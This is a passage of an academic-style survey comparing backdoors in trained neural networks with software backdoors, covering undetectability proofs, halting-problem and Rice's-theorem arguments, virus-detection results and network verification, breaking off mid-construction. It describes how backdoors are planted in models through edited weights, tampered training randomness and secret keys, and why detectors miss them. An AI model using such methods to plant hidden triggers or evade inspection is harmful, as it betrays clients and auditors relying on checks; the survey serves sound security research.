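# Do neural-network backdoors differ in kind from software backdoors? Undetectability proofs and the halting-problem analogy

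## What a backdoor is, in a program and in a trained network

In computer security, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a program and that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. For example, a login program compares the password a user types with the one on file and lets the user in if they match. A dishonest programmer could add a second comparison so that the program also accepts one fixed password that only the programmer knows, but otherwise works normally.

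Machine-learning models can have backdoors too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The company builds the model to approve any application whose low-order digits contain a secret pattern. For example, a customer might request 20,017 instead of 20,000. The company can then tell customers which digits to change, for a fee. The bank tests the model on applications it has set aside, finds it accurate and starts using it.

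Security researchers use the word "backdoor" for both cases. They disagree about whether the two differ in kind, and about whether anyone can prove that a backdoor of either kind is undetectable. The answers affect whether it is useful for the bank to inspect the delivered model.

### Code and weights

A programmer writes source code in a language that people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a long list of elementary instructions for the processor, such as fetching a number, adding two numbers, comparing them, or jumping to another point in the list if they are equal. The second password in the login program becomes a constant, a comparison and a jump. A patient reader of the binary can find all three unless the programmer has taken some trouble to disguise them.

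A neural network is trained rather than written line by line. Its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between artificial neurons, generally start out random. As Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains, the network then processes a large catalogue of examples while the training procedure adjusts the weights, until the network sorts the examples correctly. Running the trained network on a new input is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

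The arithmetic of inference is simple. A feedforward network arranges its nodes in layers, and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes the value of node $i$ in layer $\ell$ as

$$y_{\ell i} = \sigma_{\ell i}\Big(\sum_j c^{(\ell-1)}_{ji}\, y_{(\ell-1)j} + b_{\ell i}\Big).$$

Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer below by weights $c$, adds up the results, adds a constant $b$, and applies a simple function $\sigma$. In a ReLU network, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network therefore performs the same list of multiplications, additions and small nonlinear steps for every input.

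Such a list can still encode a password check. Take three bits $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and a node that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$. The node outputs 1 on the pattern 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the other seven patterns. Goldwasser and colleagues restate the general result, which is old, as a lemma. For any circuit of logic gates in which each gate has a bounded number of inputs, there is a network of the same depth that computes the same function. An attacker can also set the weights without training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of already trained networks directly, whereas earlier attackers had tampered with the training data or the training code.

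In the three-bit example, anyone can read the pattern from the weights 1, −1, 1. A practical network may have millions of weights or more, and no programmer chose them individually for a purpose that an inspector could look up.

### Triggers, keys and detectors

A trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that sets off the planted behaviour. For image classifiers the usual example is a small patch, such as the four-by-four-pixel checkerboard in the lower-left corner that Hong and colleagues mention. A backdoor key is secret information that lets its holder turn ordinary inputs into triggering ones. In the login program, the password is both trigger and key. The two differ when each input needs its own trigger, as when the right low-order digits depend on the rest of the application. Someone who has seen one triggering application then still does not know how to make another.

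Goldwasser and colleagues define this formally with two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier $\tilde h$ that outputs +1 or −1, and returns it with a key. The second, Activate, takes an input $x$ and the key and returns an input $x'$ within a set distance $\gamma$ of $x$, such that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The distance is limited because the customer must still be asking for roughly the same loan. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler definition, in which an attacker must change a function on one randomly chosen input and leave it the same almost everywhere else.

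*ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors by automated testing, defines a backdoor in ordinary software as a hidden mechanism, built by developers, that grants undue privileges to users who know about it. The paper lists popular open-source projects into which someone injected a backdoor, including the programming language PHP, the file servers ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and the compression tool xz.

A detector is any procedure that tries to tell whether a program or model has a backdoor. How well it can do this depends on its access. With black-box access, it can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, it can also read the architecture and weights. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, include the training data in white-box access as well. A white-box detector can therefore check everything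 a black-box detector can. For software, black-box access corresponds to running the program, and white-box access to reading its binary.

The bank's own test is weaker than either because it uses only ordinary applications. If the secret pattern fixes 20 bits of an application, and those bits vary freely among honest customers, about one in a million honest applications contains the pattern.

### Bugs and adversarial examples

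Intent separates a backdoor from a bug, and it is hard to infer from code. GitHub's security report, *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), defines backdoors as vulnerabilities planted on purpose and calls those disguised as honest mistakes "bugdoors". GitHub's analysts found that 17% of a random sample of 521 security advisories concerned explicitly malicious behaviour such as backdoor attempts. They concede that a good backdoor can be indistinguishable from a normal programming error, so an investigator needs other indicators to establish intent.

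Definitions also differ on whether a backdoor must be intentional. *ROSA* counts a forgotten debugging login as an unintentional backdoor. Under a definition that requires intent, the same login is a bug, although an intruder who learns of it gets in just as easily. A detector that sees only the finished program or network can at best find the mechanism, not the intent behind it.

Trained networks can also misbehave on specially chosen inputs even when they were trained honestly. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network misclassify it. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples in several ways. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor even where honest training would produce a model with no adversarial examples. The trainer can do this by tampering only with the random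 numbers used in training, while otherwise following the prescribed procedure. Using the backdoor requires the key, whereas anyone might exploit a natural adversarial example. The backdoor also needs smaller changes to the input. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, natural adversarial examples need a change of size about $\sqrt d$, while the planted ones need about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, those sizes are 100 and 10, ignoring constants.

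A backdoor key does not always give its holder an advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The definition of an undetectable backdoor allows this because it requires that nobody can tell the dishonest model from an honest one, but does not specify how much advantage the key must give.

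### Senses of "undetectable"

The word has at least five meanings in this literature, and a proof of one is seldom a proof of another.

The first, undecidability, comes from computability theory. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every instance, however long it runs. By Rice's theorem, as the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) summarise it, every non-trivial property of the behaviour of computer programs is undecidable, and "accepts a secret password" looks like such a property. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for all programs, but any single program either has the property or doesn't, and somebody may well find out which. An algorithm that always stops with the right answer would refute a claim of undecidability. If the claim concerns a narrower family of objects, the algorithm only has to work for that family.

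A question can be decidable and still out of reach. It is intractable if computer scientists believe that some instances need more than polynomial time, meaning time that grows faster than any fixed power of the instance's size. Wurm studies this version for ReLU networks. Given a network $N$, a set $I$ of input positions, a finite set $G$ of permitted values, a region $A$ of inputs and a target class $j$, the question is whether

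$$\exists\, \tau \in G^I \;\; \forall x \in A: \quad \arg\max_{j'} N(x[I \mapsto \tau])_{j'} = j,$$

that is, whether some patch $\tau$ forces the verdict $j$ on every input that carries it. Trying every patch would settle the matter eventually. A patch of sixteen black-or-white pixels has 65,536 versions, but with 256 shades of grey it has about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and each version needs a check against all inputs.

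Wurm proves the problem complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$, so it is as hard as any question of the form "is there an x that works against every y?" where a given x can be checked against a given y in polynomial time. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would therefore prove P = NP. This is a worst-case result, so many actual networks could still be easy to check.

Cryptographers compare distributions instead. Honest training, the procedure the client asked for, involves random choices, so it produces a distribution over models, and the dishonest procedure produces another. The two are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test $T$, which may itself make random choices, satisfies

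$$\big|\Pr[T(h)=1] - \Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)},$$

where $h$ is an honest model, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $n$ a number that sets the scale of the problem. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every fixed $k$; the term for this is "negligible". Black-box and white-box undetectability differ only in what $T$ receives. The same pair of definitions reappears, for language models among others, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024).

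Proofs of this kind assume that some mathematical problem is hard. One fast test with more than a negligible advantage would refute both the claim of undetectability and that assumption. Wurm notes that the cryptographic result and the worst-case result do not imply each other, because the first is about models from a particular dishonest procedure, while the second is about the hardest networks that could exist.

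Statistical undetectability places no limit on the detector's computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test could have in telling the two apart. For networks that meet certain conditions and whose first layer is a fixed random matrix compressing $n$ input numbers to $m$, the distance is about $\sqrt{m/n}$ up to logarithmic factors. This is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Reducing it to one in a thousand would require $n$ to be a million times $m$.

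Unlimited computation does not help detect the backdoor. An exhaustive search would find the secret, but honest networks also contain pairs of inputs of the kind the backdoor exploits, so finding such a pair proves nothing about who made the model. The closeness of the two distributions is proved without a hardness assumption, so only an error in the proof could refute it. When applied to a particular model, the claim also fails if the real training procedure does not meet the theorem's conditions.

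The weakest sense of "undetectable" is that nobody has found the backdoor so far, a claim that one better detector would refute. Hong and colleagues showed this much when their edited networks evaded many existing defences, and Goldwasser and colleagues remark that no hardness result supports it. Even a faithful implementation of a provably undetectable construction offers no stronger guarantee if it is small. Collins and colleagues built one with at most 128 input dimensions, and their statistical tests could not tell the backdoored models from clean ones. They warn that the hardness proofs hold only as the dimensions grow, and that passing the tests does not make these sizes secure.

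### The positions

Hong and colleagues hold that the two kinds of backdoor are alike in the respect that matters, because nobody can automatically detect and remove every malicious fragment of code in a binary, and they expect the same of malicious changes to weights. Others think networks hide backdoors better, because honest training leaves random-looking numbers in the finished model and a dishonest trainer can provably conceal a pattern among them. The main support for this view comes from the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues. A third view is that networks are easier to clean. Goldwasser's co-author Or Zamir told Quanta Magazine that the results of their 2022 paper do not rule out scrubbing a network without detecting anything, much as people use hand sanitizer without first checking that their hands are dirty. The second and third views are compatible,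 since a network could hide a backdoor better than a program does and still be easier to clean.

The remaining position is that the halting problem settles the question for both programs and trained networks, because no algorithm can decide what an arbitrary program will do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) defends a narrower version. It attributes undecidability to agents, meaning language models coupled to a computer on which they can run their own programs, and describes the language model by itself as a finite object. If an agent's memory and running time are also limited, its safety becomes decidable but remains intractable.

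## The argument from the halting problem and Rice's theorem

Security researchers have appealed to the halting problem since the 1980s. *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) lists examples from papers on malicious software, including a 2005 magazine article that declares there "isn't (and never will be)" a general test for malicious code. Most of the listed papers state such results without proof. The proof is only a few lines long, and its implications for backdoors depend on the details.

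### Turing's proof and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, from a program's text, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Any input the program needs can be included in the text. Running the program is not enough. Evans (2017) points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a tester who gives up after a million steps will be wrong about a program that stops after 1,000,001. The tester could also watch for a repeated configuration, meaning the same memory contents at the same instruction, because a program that returns to an earlier configuration will loop forever. But some programs run forever without repeating a configuration, because they keep using more memory.

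Turing's argument excludes every other method as well. Suppose there were a program HALTS that always finishes and always answers correctly. A programmer could then write a program CONTRARY with these instructions:

> Run HALTS on the text of CONTRARY. If the answer is "stops", loop forever. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

CONTRARY loops forever if HALTS returns "stops", and stops if HALTS returns "runs forever". HALTS is wrong about CONTRARY either way, so it cannot exist. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing distinguished "circular" machines, which write down only finitely many digits, from "circle-free" ones. Later authors restated his result in terms of halting.

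Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from halting to almost anything a program might compute. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a modern statement. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program $e$ computes, which has no value on inputs where the program never stops. A property of programs is then a set $P$ of program numbers. The property is semantic (Dantsin and Wolpert's word is "extensional") if

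$$\varphi_m = \varphi_n \implies (m \in P \iff n \in P).$$

A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. The property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about how a program runs. Hemaspaandra and Rothe's *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. Anyone can decide this by running the program for seven steps.

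Rice's theorem applies to a backdoor in a login program if one leaves intent aside. The relevant property is that some input makes the program admit a user whose password does not match the one on file. Programs that compute the same function either all have this property or all lack it, and some programs have it while others don't, so no algorithm decides it for all programs. The example depends on knowing what a login program ought to do. *TriggerScope* (2016), a paper on finding malicious behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances, says such behaviour is very hard to identify without a specification of what is normal.

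### Two reductions

The undecidability of backdoors can also be proved directly, by showing that a perfect detector would solve the halting problem. Let $G$ be an honest login program, $t$ a fixed input that $G$ refuses, and $M$ any program at all. Build a new program:

$$B_M(x) = \begin{cases} G(x) & \text{if } x \neq t,\\ \text{run } M \text{, then admit the user} & \text{if } x = t.\end{cases}$$

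$B_M$ discards $M$'s output, so $M$ cannot admit anyone itself. If $M$ stops, $B_M$ admits anyone who types $t$. If $M$ runs forever, $B_M$ hangs on $t$ and never admits an impostor. A detector that was right about every $B_M$ would therefore determine whether each $M$ stops. Giving the detector all the code, and even $t$, doesn't help, because the only open question is whether $M$ stops.

An inspector might reply that a login program has no business running forever, and accept only programs that always stop. The problem survives that restriction. Treat the input as a number $n$ and build:

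$$C_M(n) = \begin{cases} \text{admit the user} & \text{if } M \text{ stops within } n \text{ steps},\\ G(n) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$C_M$ simulates at most $n$ steps of $M$ and then accepts or rejects, so it stops on every input, and anyone can test a particular $n$ by running $C_M$ on it. But an input on which $C_M$ wrongly admits somebody exists exactly when $M$ stops, so whether there is one is still undecidable. As written, if one number triggers a wrong admission, every larger number does too. Replacing "within $n$ steps" with "at exactly step $n$" leaves at most one triggering input, which is closer to a real backdoor.

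$C_M$ is hard to inspect because it accepts infinitely many inputs. An inspector can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, and will eventually reach the trigger if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends. The inspector also can't calculate in advance how far to search. A formula that gave a safe stopping point for every $C_M$ would also give a limit on how long $M$ can run before halting, and running $M$ up to that limit would solve the halting problem. If the program accepted only numbers below some fixed bound, trying them all would show whether it had a trigger, which is why the finite size of a trained network's input matters later.

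An inspector can check a sufficiently simple program for a backdoor even if its input can be any length. A finite automaton, for example, reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of $k$ states it is in. If it accepts any string, it accepts one with fewer than $k$ symbols, because a longer route through the states must contain a loop that can be removed. To compare a suspect automaton with an honest one, an inspector can build a third automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which the two differ, and check whether it accepts anything. This method fails for $C_M$ because $C_M$ can simulate an arbitrary machine for as many steps as its input allows.

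### Viruses that contradict their detectors

Fred Cohen applied the same reasoning to computer viruses. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly modified. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he supposes that a procedure $D$ can tell from a program's text whether it is a virus. He then describes a program that runs $D$ on itself and infects other programs only if $D$ answers that it is not a virus, so $D$ is wrong whichever answer it gives.

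Cohen assumes a Turing-style general-purpose computer with unlimited memory and requires the detector to be right about every program. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* (Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, 2017) credits Franz Steinparz with noticing a small gap in the 1984 proof. If $D$ is itself a virus, running it spreads an infection whatever its output, so $D$ can correctly classify the contradictory program as a virus. Cohen closed the gap in 1989 with a reduction from the halting problem. Evans's version of that reduction builds a program that runs an arbitrary program $P$ and then infects a file. Since $P$ might itself contain a virus, Evans first redirects everything $P$ writes to a temporary copy of the file system. This serves the same purpose as discarding $M$'s output in $B_M$.

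Cohen's result leaves room for a perfect detector for each virus separately. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that some viruses have none. The difference is in the order of the quantifiers:

$$\text{Cohen: } \forall A\, \exists V \qquad\qquad \text{Chess and White: } \exists V\, \forall A$$

where each line continues "algorithm $A$ does not detect virus $V$". Cohen finds a different troublesome virus for each detector, while Chess and White describe one that defeats them all.

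Chess and White treat a virus as a family of programs, each of which can eventually produce all the others. Each member of their family $W$ runs a subroutine on its own text and spreads only if the subroutine returns "false". Before spreading, it replaces the subroutine with a random program. For any proposed detector for $W$, there is a program that uses that detector as its subroutine. If the detector returns "true", the program exits without spreading and so is not a virus. If it returns "false", the program spreads and belongs to $W$, so the detector is wrong either way. Chess and White also consider a looser standard, under which a detector may report $W$ in a program that carries some other virus. No detector meets that standard either, because the program on which it fails is either harmless or a member of $W$.

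This proof also depends on idealisations. $W$ needs an unlimited stream of random bits, although an appendix describes a variant that works through all possible subroutines in order and needs no randomness. Chess and White's virus is also undetectable only as an infinite family. A scanner could still recognise any copy that somebody had already found, by comparing files bit by bit. Cohen was therefore right about single files when he wrote in 1984 that a particular detection scheme can catch any particular virus, such as one whose first line is always 1234567.

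The authors claim little practical significance for their result. They remark that no user would object if a scanner wrongly flagged a program that runs the scanner and then does not spread, since such a program closely resembles ones that do spread. They call their title deliberately provocative and see no reason why a scanner could not detect these viruses well enough for practical purposes. In their view, Cohen's theorem is useful in practice because it lets one dismiss, without study, any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown".

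### Limits on time and memory

A real computer has finite memory, so it either stops or repeats a configuration, and in principle one can decide which by running it for long enough. In practice, this could take far too long. Evans's example, a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, has $2^{131{,}072}$ possible memory states, a number with 39,457 digits (Evans mistakenly gives 81).

The question is more useful when running time is limited. Bueno and colleagues studied "unpacking", in which a program decompresses or decrypts hidden code and then runs it. Whether some input makes a program unpack is undecidable if time and memory are unlimited, but decidable if there is a computable limit on memory and input size. Whether the program unpacks within $t$ steps on some input is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Because reading input takes time,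 the step limit also limits how much input can matter. The same limit would make the question decidable for $C_M$, but it would ignore triggers that take longer to act.

No known method quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem, but engineers solve large instances anyway. Bueno and colleagues point to tools for checking hardware designs, which are used to prove that a circuit can never reach a forbidden state. In the early 1980s these tools listed states one by one and could handle about 16 one-bit storage elements. By the time of the 2013 paper they could handle about 5,000, mainly because they analyzed large sets of states together. That is still far fewer than the 131,072 bits in Evans's small computer, and such a search can succeed only if the circuit has some structure to exploit.

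### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out detectors that always return an answer and are never wrong. Relaxing either requirement makes detection possible. For deciding whether to run a program, the most useful relaxation is to let the checker return "unknown". Such a checker is sound if it never certifies a program that has the fault, and complete if it certifies every program that lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no checker for a non-trivial semantic property can be sound, complete, and guaranteed to finish on every program. A sound checker is easy to build, since one that always returns "unknown" is sound, so the practical work is making that result rare.

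Malware scanners can use the same approach in the other direction, giving a definite answer only when they find something. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool by Mihai Christodorescu and others that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour and returns "yes" or "don't know". Although the general matching problem is undecidable, the tool recognised all seven variants of the email worm Netsky and all seven of Bagle in the test set. It missed all seven variants of a third worm, Sober, because the prototype could not match calls to a particular Microsoft library. It passed 97.78% of the harmless programs tested and could not disassemble the rest.

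A person can also prove something about one program without a method for all programs. Dantsin and Wolpert note that the general impossibility results do not rule out verified software. The best-known examples are seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code does only what a formal specification allows, and CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source program specifies. If someone had added a secret password that the specification did not allow to seL4's C code, the proof would fail. The proofs took a great deal of expert labour, and the original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct, but neither limitation follows from Rice's theorem.

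Programmers can make checking easier by writing in a language that cannot express the hard cases. Evans observes that a program without backward jumps always finishes. Cohen considered a system that can only display a file, where infection is impossible because nothing can modify a program. He thought this might suit a mail system or a fixed database but not software development. Guaranteeing that every program stops is not enough to make backdoors decidable, as $C_M$ shows. The language must also restrict the inputs, or what a program can do with them.

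Finally, the customer can require the supplier to prove that a program is safe. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed "proof-carrying code", in which the supplier provides a formal proof that the program obeys the customer's safety rules. Finding such a proof may be hard, but checking one is mechanical and always finishes. The customer refuses any program whose proof is missing or faulty. This rules out some safe programs because nobody has found a proof for them, but the customer never needs to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

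### Single programs

Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program, so neither theorem makes any individual backdoor undetectable. For a single program, one of two simple algorithms is correct, either the one that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no", although we may not know which.

A stronger argument about individual programs uses Gödel's theorem instead of Turing's. Let $M$ be a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and stops if it finds one. Then $C_M$ has a backdoor exactly when those axioms are inconsistent. If they are consistent, $C_M$ is clean, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms do not suffice to prove it. An inspector who insisted on such a proof could never accept $C_M$.

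However, this argument does not show that any backdoor is undetectable. It shows that some clean programs cannot be certified as clean. If a login program admits an impostor on some input, that input is a finite proof of the flaw, because anyone can run the program on it and see the result. The input might stay secret because finding it takes too long, but neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's implies that the search is long for any program an attacker would actually write.

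Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, regarded the general problem as undecidable but built a tool, MineSweeper, that found the trigger in every piece of malware it was tested on, in between 2 and 28 minutes. They dealt with programs such as the MyDoom worm, which attacked websites on particular dates, and keyloggers that record keystrokes only for particular sites. As Selçuk and colleagues describe it, MineSweeper follows the different paths through a program, writes a formula for the condition that leads to each path, and has a solver look for an input that satisfies the formula. For the login program with a second password, the formula would set the input equal to a certain constant, and the solver would return the password. MineSweeper offers no guarantee for other programs, and an attacker can make the formula hard to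 solve by having the program compare a cryptographically scrambled version of the input instead of the input itself.

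## Whether that argument reaches a trained network

Several authors have applied the halting problem to artificial intelligence as a whole. The best-known paper is *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. It proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program $R$ and input $D$, whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm humans. The proof follows the one about the login program $B_M$. It takes any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and constructs a program that runs the machine and then performs a harmful action if the machine stops.

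That theorem is about all programs, but the paper's conclusion is about one, the superintelligent machine. The paper assumes that this machine can simulate any Turing machine, that its input may describe any program, and that its language includes an instruction that harms humans. A single fixed machine is then enough for undecidability, because the input can supply whatever program the proof needs. But such a machine has to faithfully run anything its input describes, including the harmful last step. A machine that could simulate every Turing machine but lacked the harmful instruction would be just as powerful a computer, and it would be provably harmless in the sense of the proof.

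Alfonseca and colleagues also list questions that Rice's theorem makes undecidable. One is the "password checker problem", which is to decide whether a program accepts only one input. For a program that should accept a single password, this means deciding whether it also accepts a second. They acknowledge that engineers formally verify some software, but reply that the techniques work only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and would take the state of the world as its input.

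Other papers are less careful about the assumptions. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes that artificial agents are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them", but some algorithms are easy to predict, such as one that prints 7 and stops. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) assume that sufficiently general AI systems are universal computers and argue that perfectly aligning them is mathematically unattainable. They also ran debates between existing language models, and they call the behaviour of models inherently unpredictable because of an equivalence to the halting problem. Yet each debate was certain to halt, because it ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row, or 45 minutes.

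### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result for arbitrary AI systems. They argue that engineers can instead build systems from components with a known property, combined in ways that preserve it.

Their main example is the feedforward network, which always stops because inference takes a fixed number of steps. The same is true of a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself, if it runs for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the input has $L$ bits and there is a "judge", a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. An inspector can then run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and check every output with the judge. This settles whether the network ever misbehaves, but it takes far too long for realistic $L$.

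Guaranteed halting is not enough to make a system's other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues conclude from this that it is. The program $C_M$, which admits a user on input $n$ if the machine $M$ stops within $n$ steps, always halts, but whether it has a trigger is still undecidable. The feedforward example works because its input size is also fixed. A fixed limit on the total number of steps would also be enough, because it limits how much input the program can read. The global step counter that Melo and colleagues propose for AI systems provides such a limit.

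They also describe how to avoid the exhaustive check by running the judge alongside the network and replacing any unacceptable output with a harmless default. The combined system is then safe by construction, whatever the network contains. For the bank, however, a suitable judge would have to determine which loans deserve approval, and the bank bought the classifier because it had no program that could do this.

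### Why Rice's theorem does not cover fixed networks

Rice's theorem holds for many kinds of computing device besides ordinary programs, and Dantsin and Wolpert state the conditions. There must be a mechanical way to turn each device into a Turing machine that computes the same function, and a mechanical way to turn any Turing machine into an equivalent device of that kind. Feedforward networks meet the first condition but fail the second, because some Turing machines run forever on some inputs and no feedforward network does.

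Programs that always stop, such as $C_M$, fail a condition of the theorem, yet questions about them can still be undecidable. A network differs from these programs because its size and its set of inputs are both fixed. To imitate $C_M$, a network would have to simulate $M$ for $n$ steps, and each step would use some of the network's layers. A network with a given number of layers can therefore simulate $M$ only up to a certain step, say the thousandth. Running $M$ for a thousand steps is an easy way to find out whether it stops by then.

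The inspector can then try every possible patch on every input. The same algorithm works for every feedforward network with digital inputs.

No computer could test every possible input to a practical network. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits that researchers often use in experiments, has 784 pixels of 8 bits each, so there are $2^{6272}$ possible images, or about $10^{1888}$. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested $10^{18}$ inputs per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than $10^{36}$.

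### The cost of verifying a ReLU network

An inspector can do much better than enumeration by using the network's structure. The basic question in this field, called reachability, is whether any input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another given set. The bank might ask whether the network approves any application from a customer with no income. If the answer is no, no trigger can make it approve one.

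Katz, Barrett and colleagues claimed in *Reluplex* (2017) that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

One half is to show that a "yes" answer always has a short proof. Sälzer and Lange use a list of which ReLU units are active as the proof, rather than the input itself, because inputs here are real numbers and nobody had shown that a suitable one can be written with a reasonable number of digits. An active unit passes its sum on unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero, so once the list is fixed, the network is a system of linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

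The node $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$, which recognises the bit pattern 1, 0, 1, shows how this works. If each input can be any number between 0 and 1, two linear problems determine whether $y$ can reach 1, one with the unit inactive and one with it active. If the unit is inactive, $y = 0$. If it is active, $y$ reaches 1 only when $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 = 2$, which requires $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$. Solving the two problems therefore recovers the password. With $n$ units there are up to $2^n$ linear problems, one for each combination of active and inactive units. Sälzer and Lange note that reachability is therefore solvable in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units, however many other nodes they have.

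The other half of the proof is to show that reachability is as hard as any problem in NP. The standard method is to translate a logical formula into a network, so that finding a suitable input means finding values that make the formula true. The difficulty is that logical variables are 0 or 1 while a network accepts everything in between. Katz and colleagues had added a small component to each input that was supposed to rule out intermediate values but let some through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

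$$z = \max\left(0, \tfrac12 - x\right) + \max\left(0, x - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12,$$

which is the distance from $x$ to $\tfrac12$, minus $\tfrac12$. It equals zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so requiring $z = 0$ forces a true-or-false choice. They went on to prove that reachability remains NP-hard for networks with one layer and a single output. An extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the upper bound for all piecewise linear activation functions and the hardness for networks that use ReLU alone.

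People have verified particular networks even though the general problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which gives about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex first searches for values that satisfy the linear equations, temporarily allowing some units to violate the ReLU rule, and then corrects those units one at a time. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when the corrections do not resolve the violation, and in the experiments it could ignore many of the units.

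Reluplex proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Each proof covers every input in its stated region. A planted trigger that produced a false "clear of conflict" in the second region would have made the proof fail, even if the inspector had never thought of backdoors.

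*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the method to handle convolutional networks, the type most associated with images, and repeats the observation that splitting is often unnecessary. Scale is the main obstacle. The original method verified networks with 300 units, ten times larger than any verified before, but four years later Sälzer and Lange wrote that no known algorithm for reachability scales to the large networks typical of real applications.

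A 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian, which Wurm cites, suggests that the hard cases don't depend on a few peculiar settings of the weights. Soltanalian adds a little random noise to every weight of a network before verification, and shows that no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

### Finding a trigger that works on every input

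The ACAS Xu proofs settle whether there is an input that produces a given behavior, which is a question with one quantifier. Asking whether a patch trigger exists takes two quantifiers, because one patch has to work on every input, so the problem is in $\Sigma_2^P$. A September 2026 preprint by Wurm translates logical formulas into networks to prove that the problem is also complete for that class. A formula with two variables is enough to show how the translation works.

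Let the variable $u$ be the part of the input that the patch covers, and $v$ the rest of the input. Take two clauses:

$$(\neg u \vee \neg v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\neg u \vee v).$$

The first says that $u$ or $v$ is false, and the second that $u$ is false or $v$ is true. Wurm builds a network $M$ that counts how many clauses an input satisfies. Each variable gets two intermediate values, one for "true" and one for "false":

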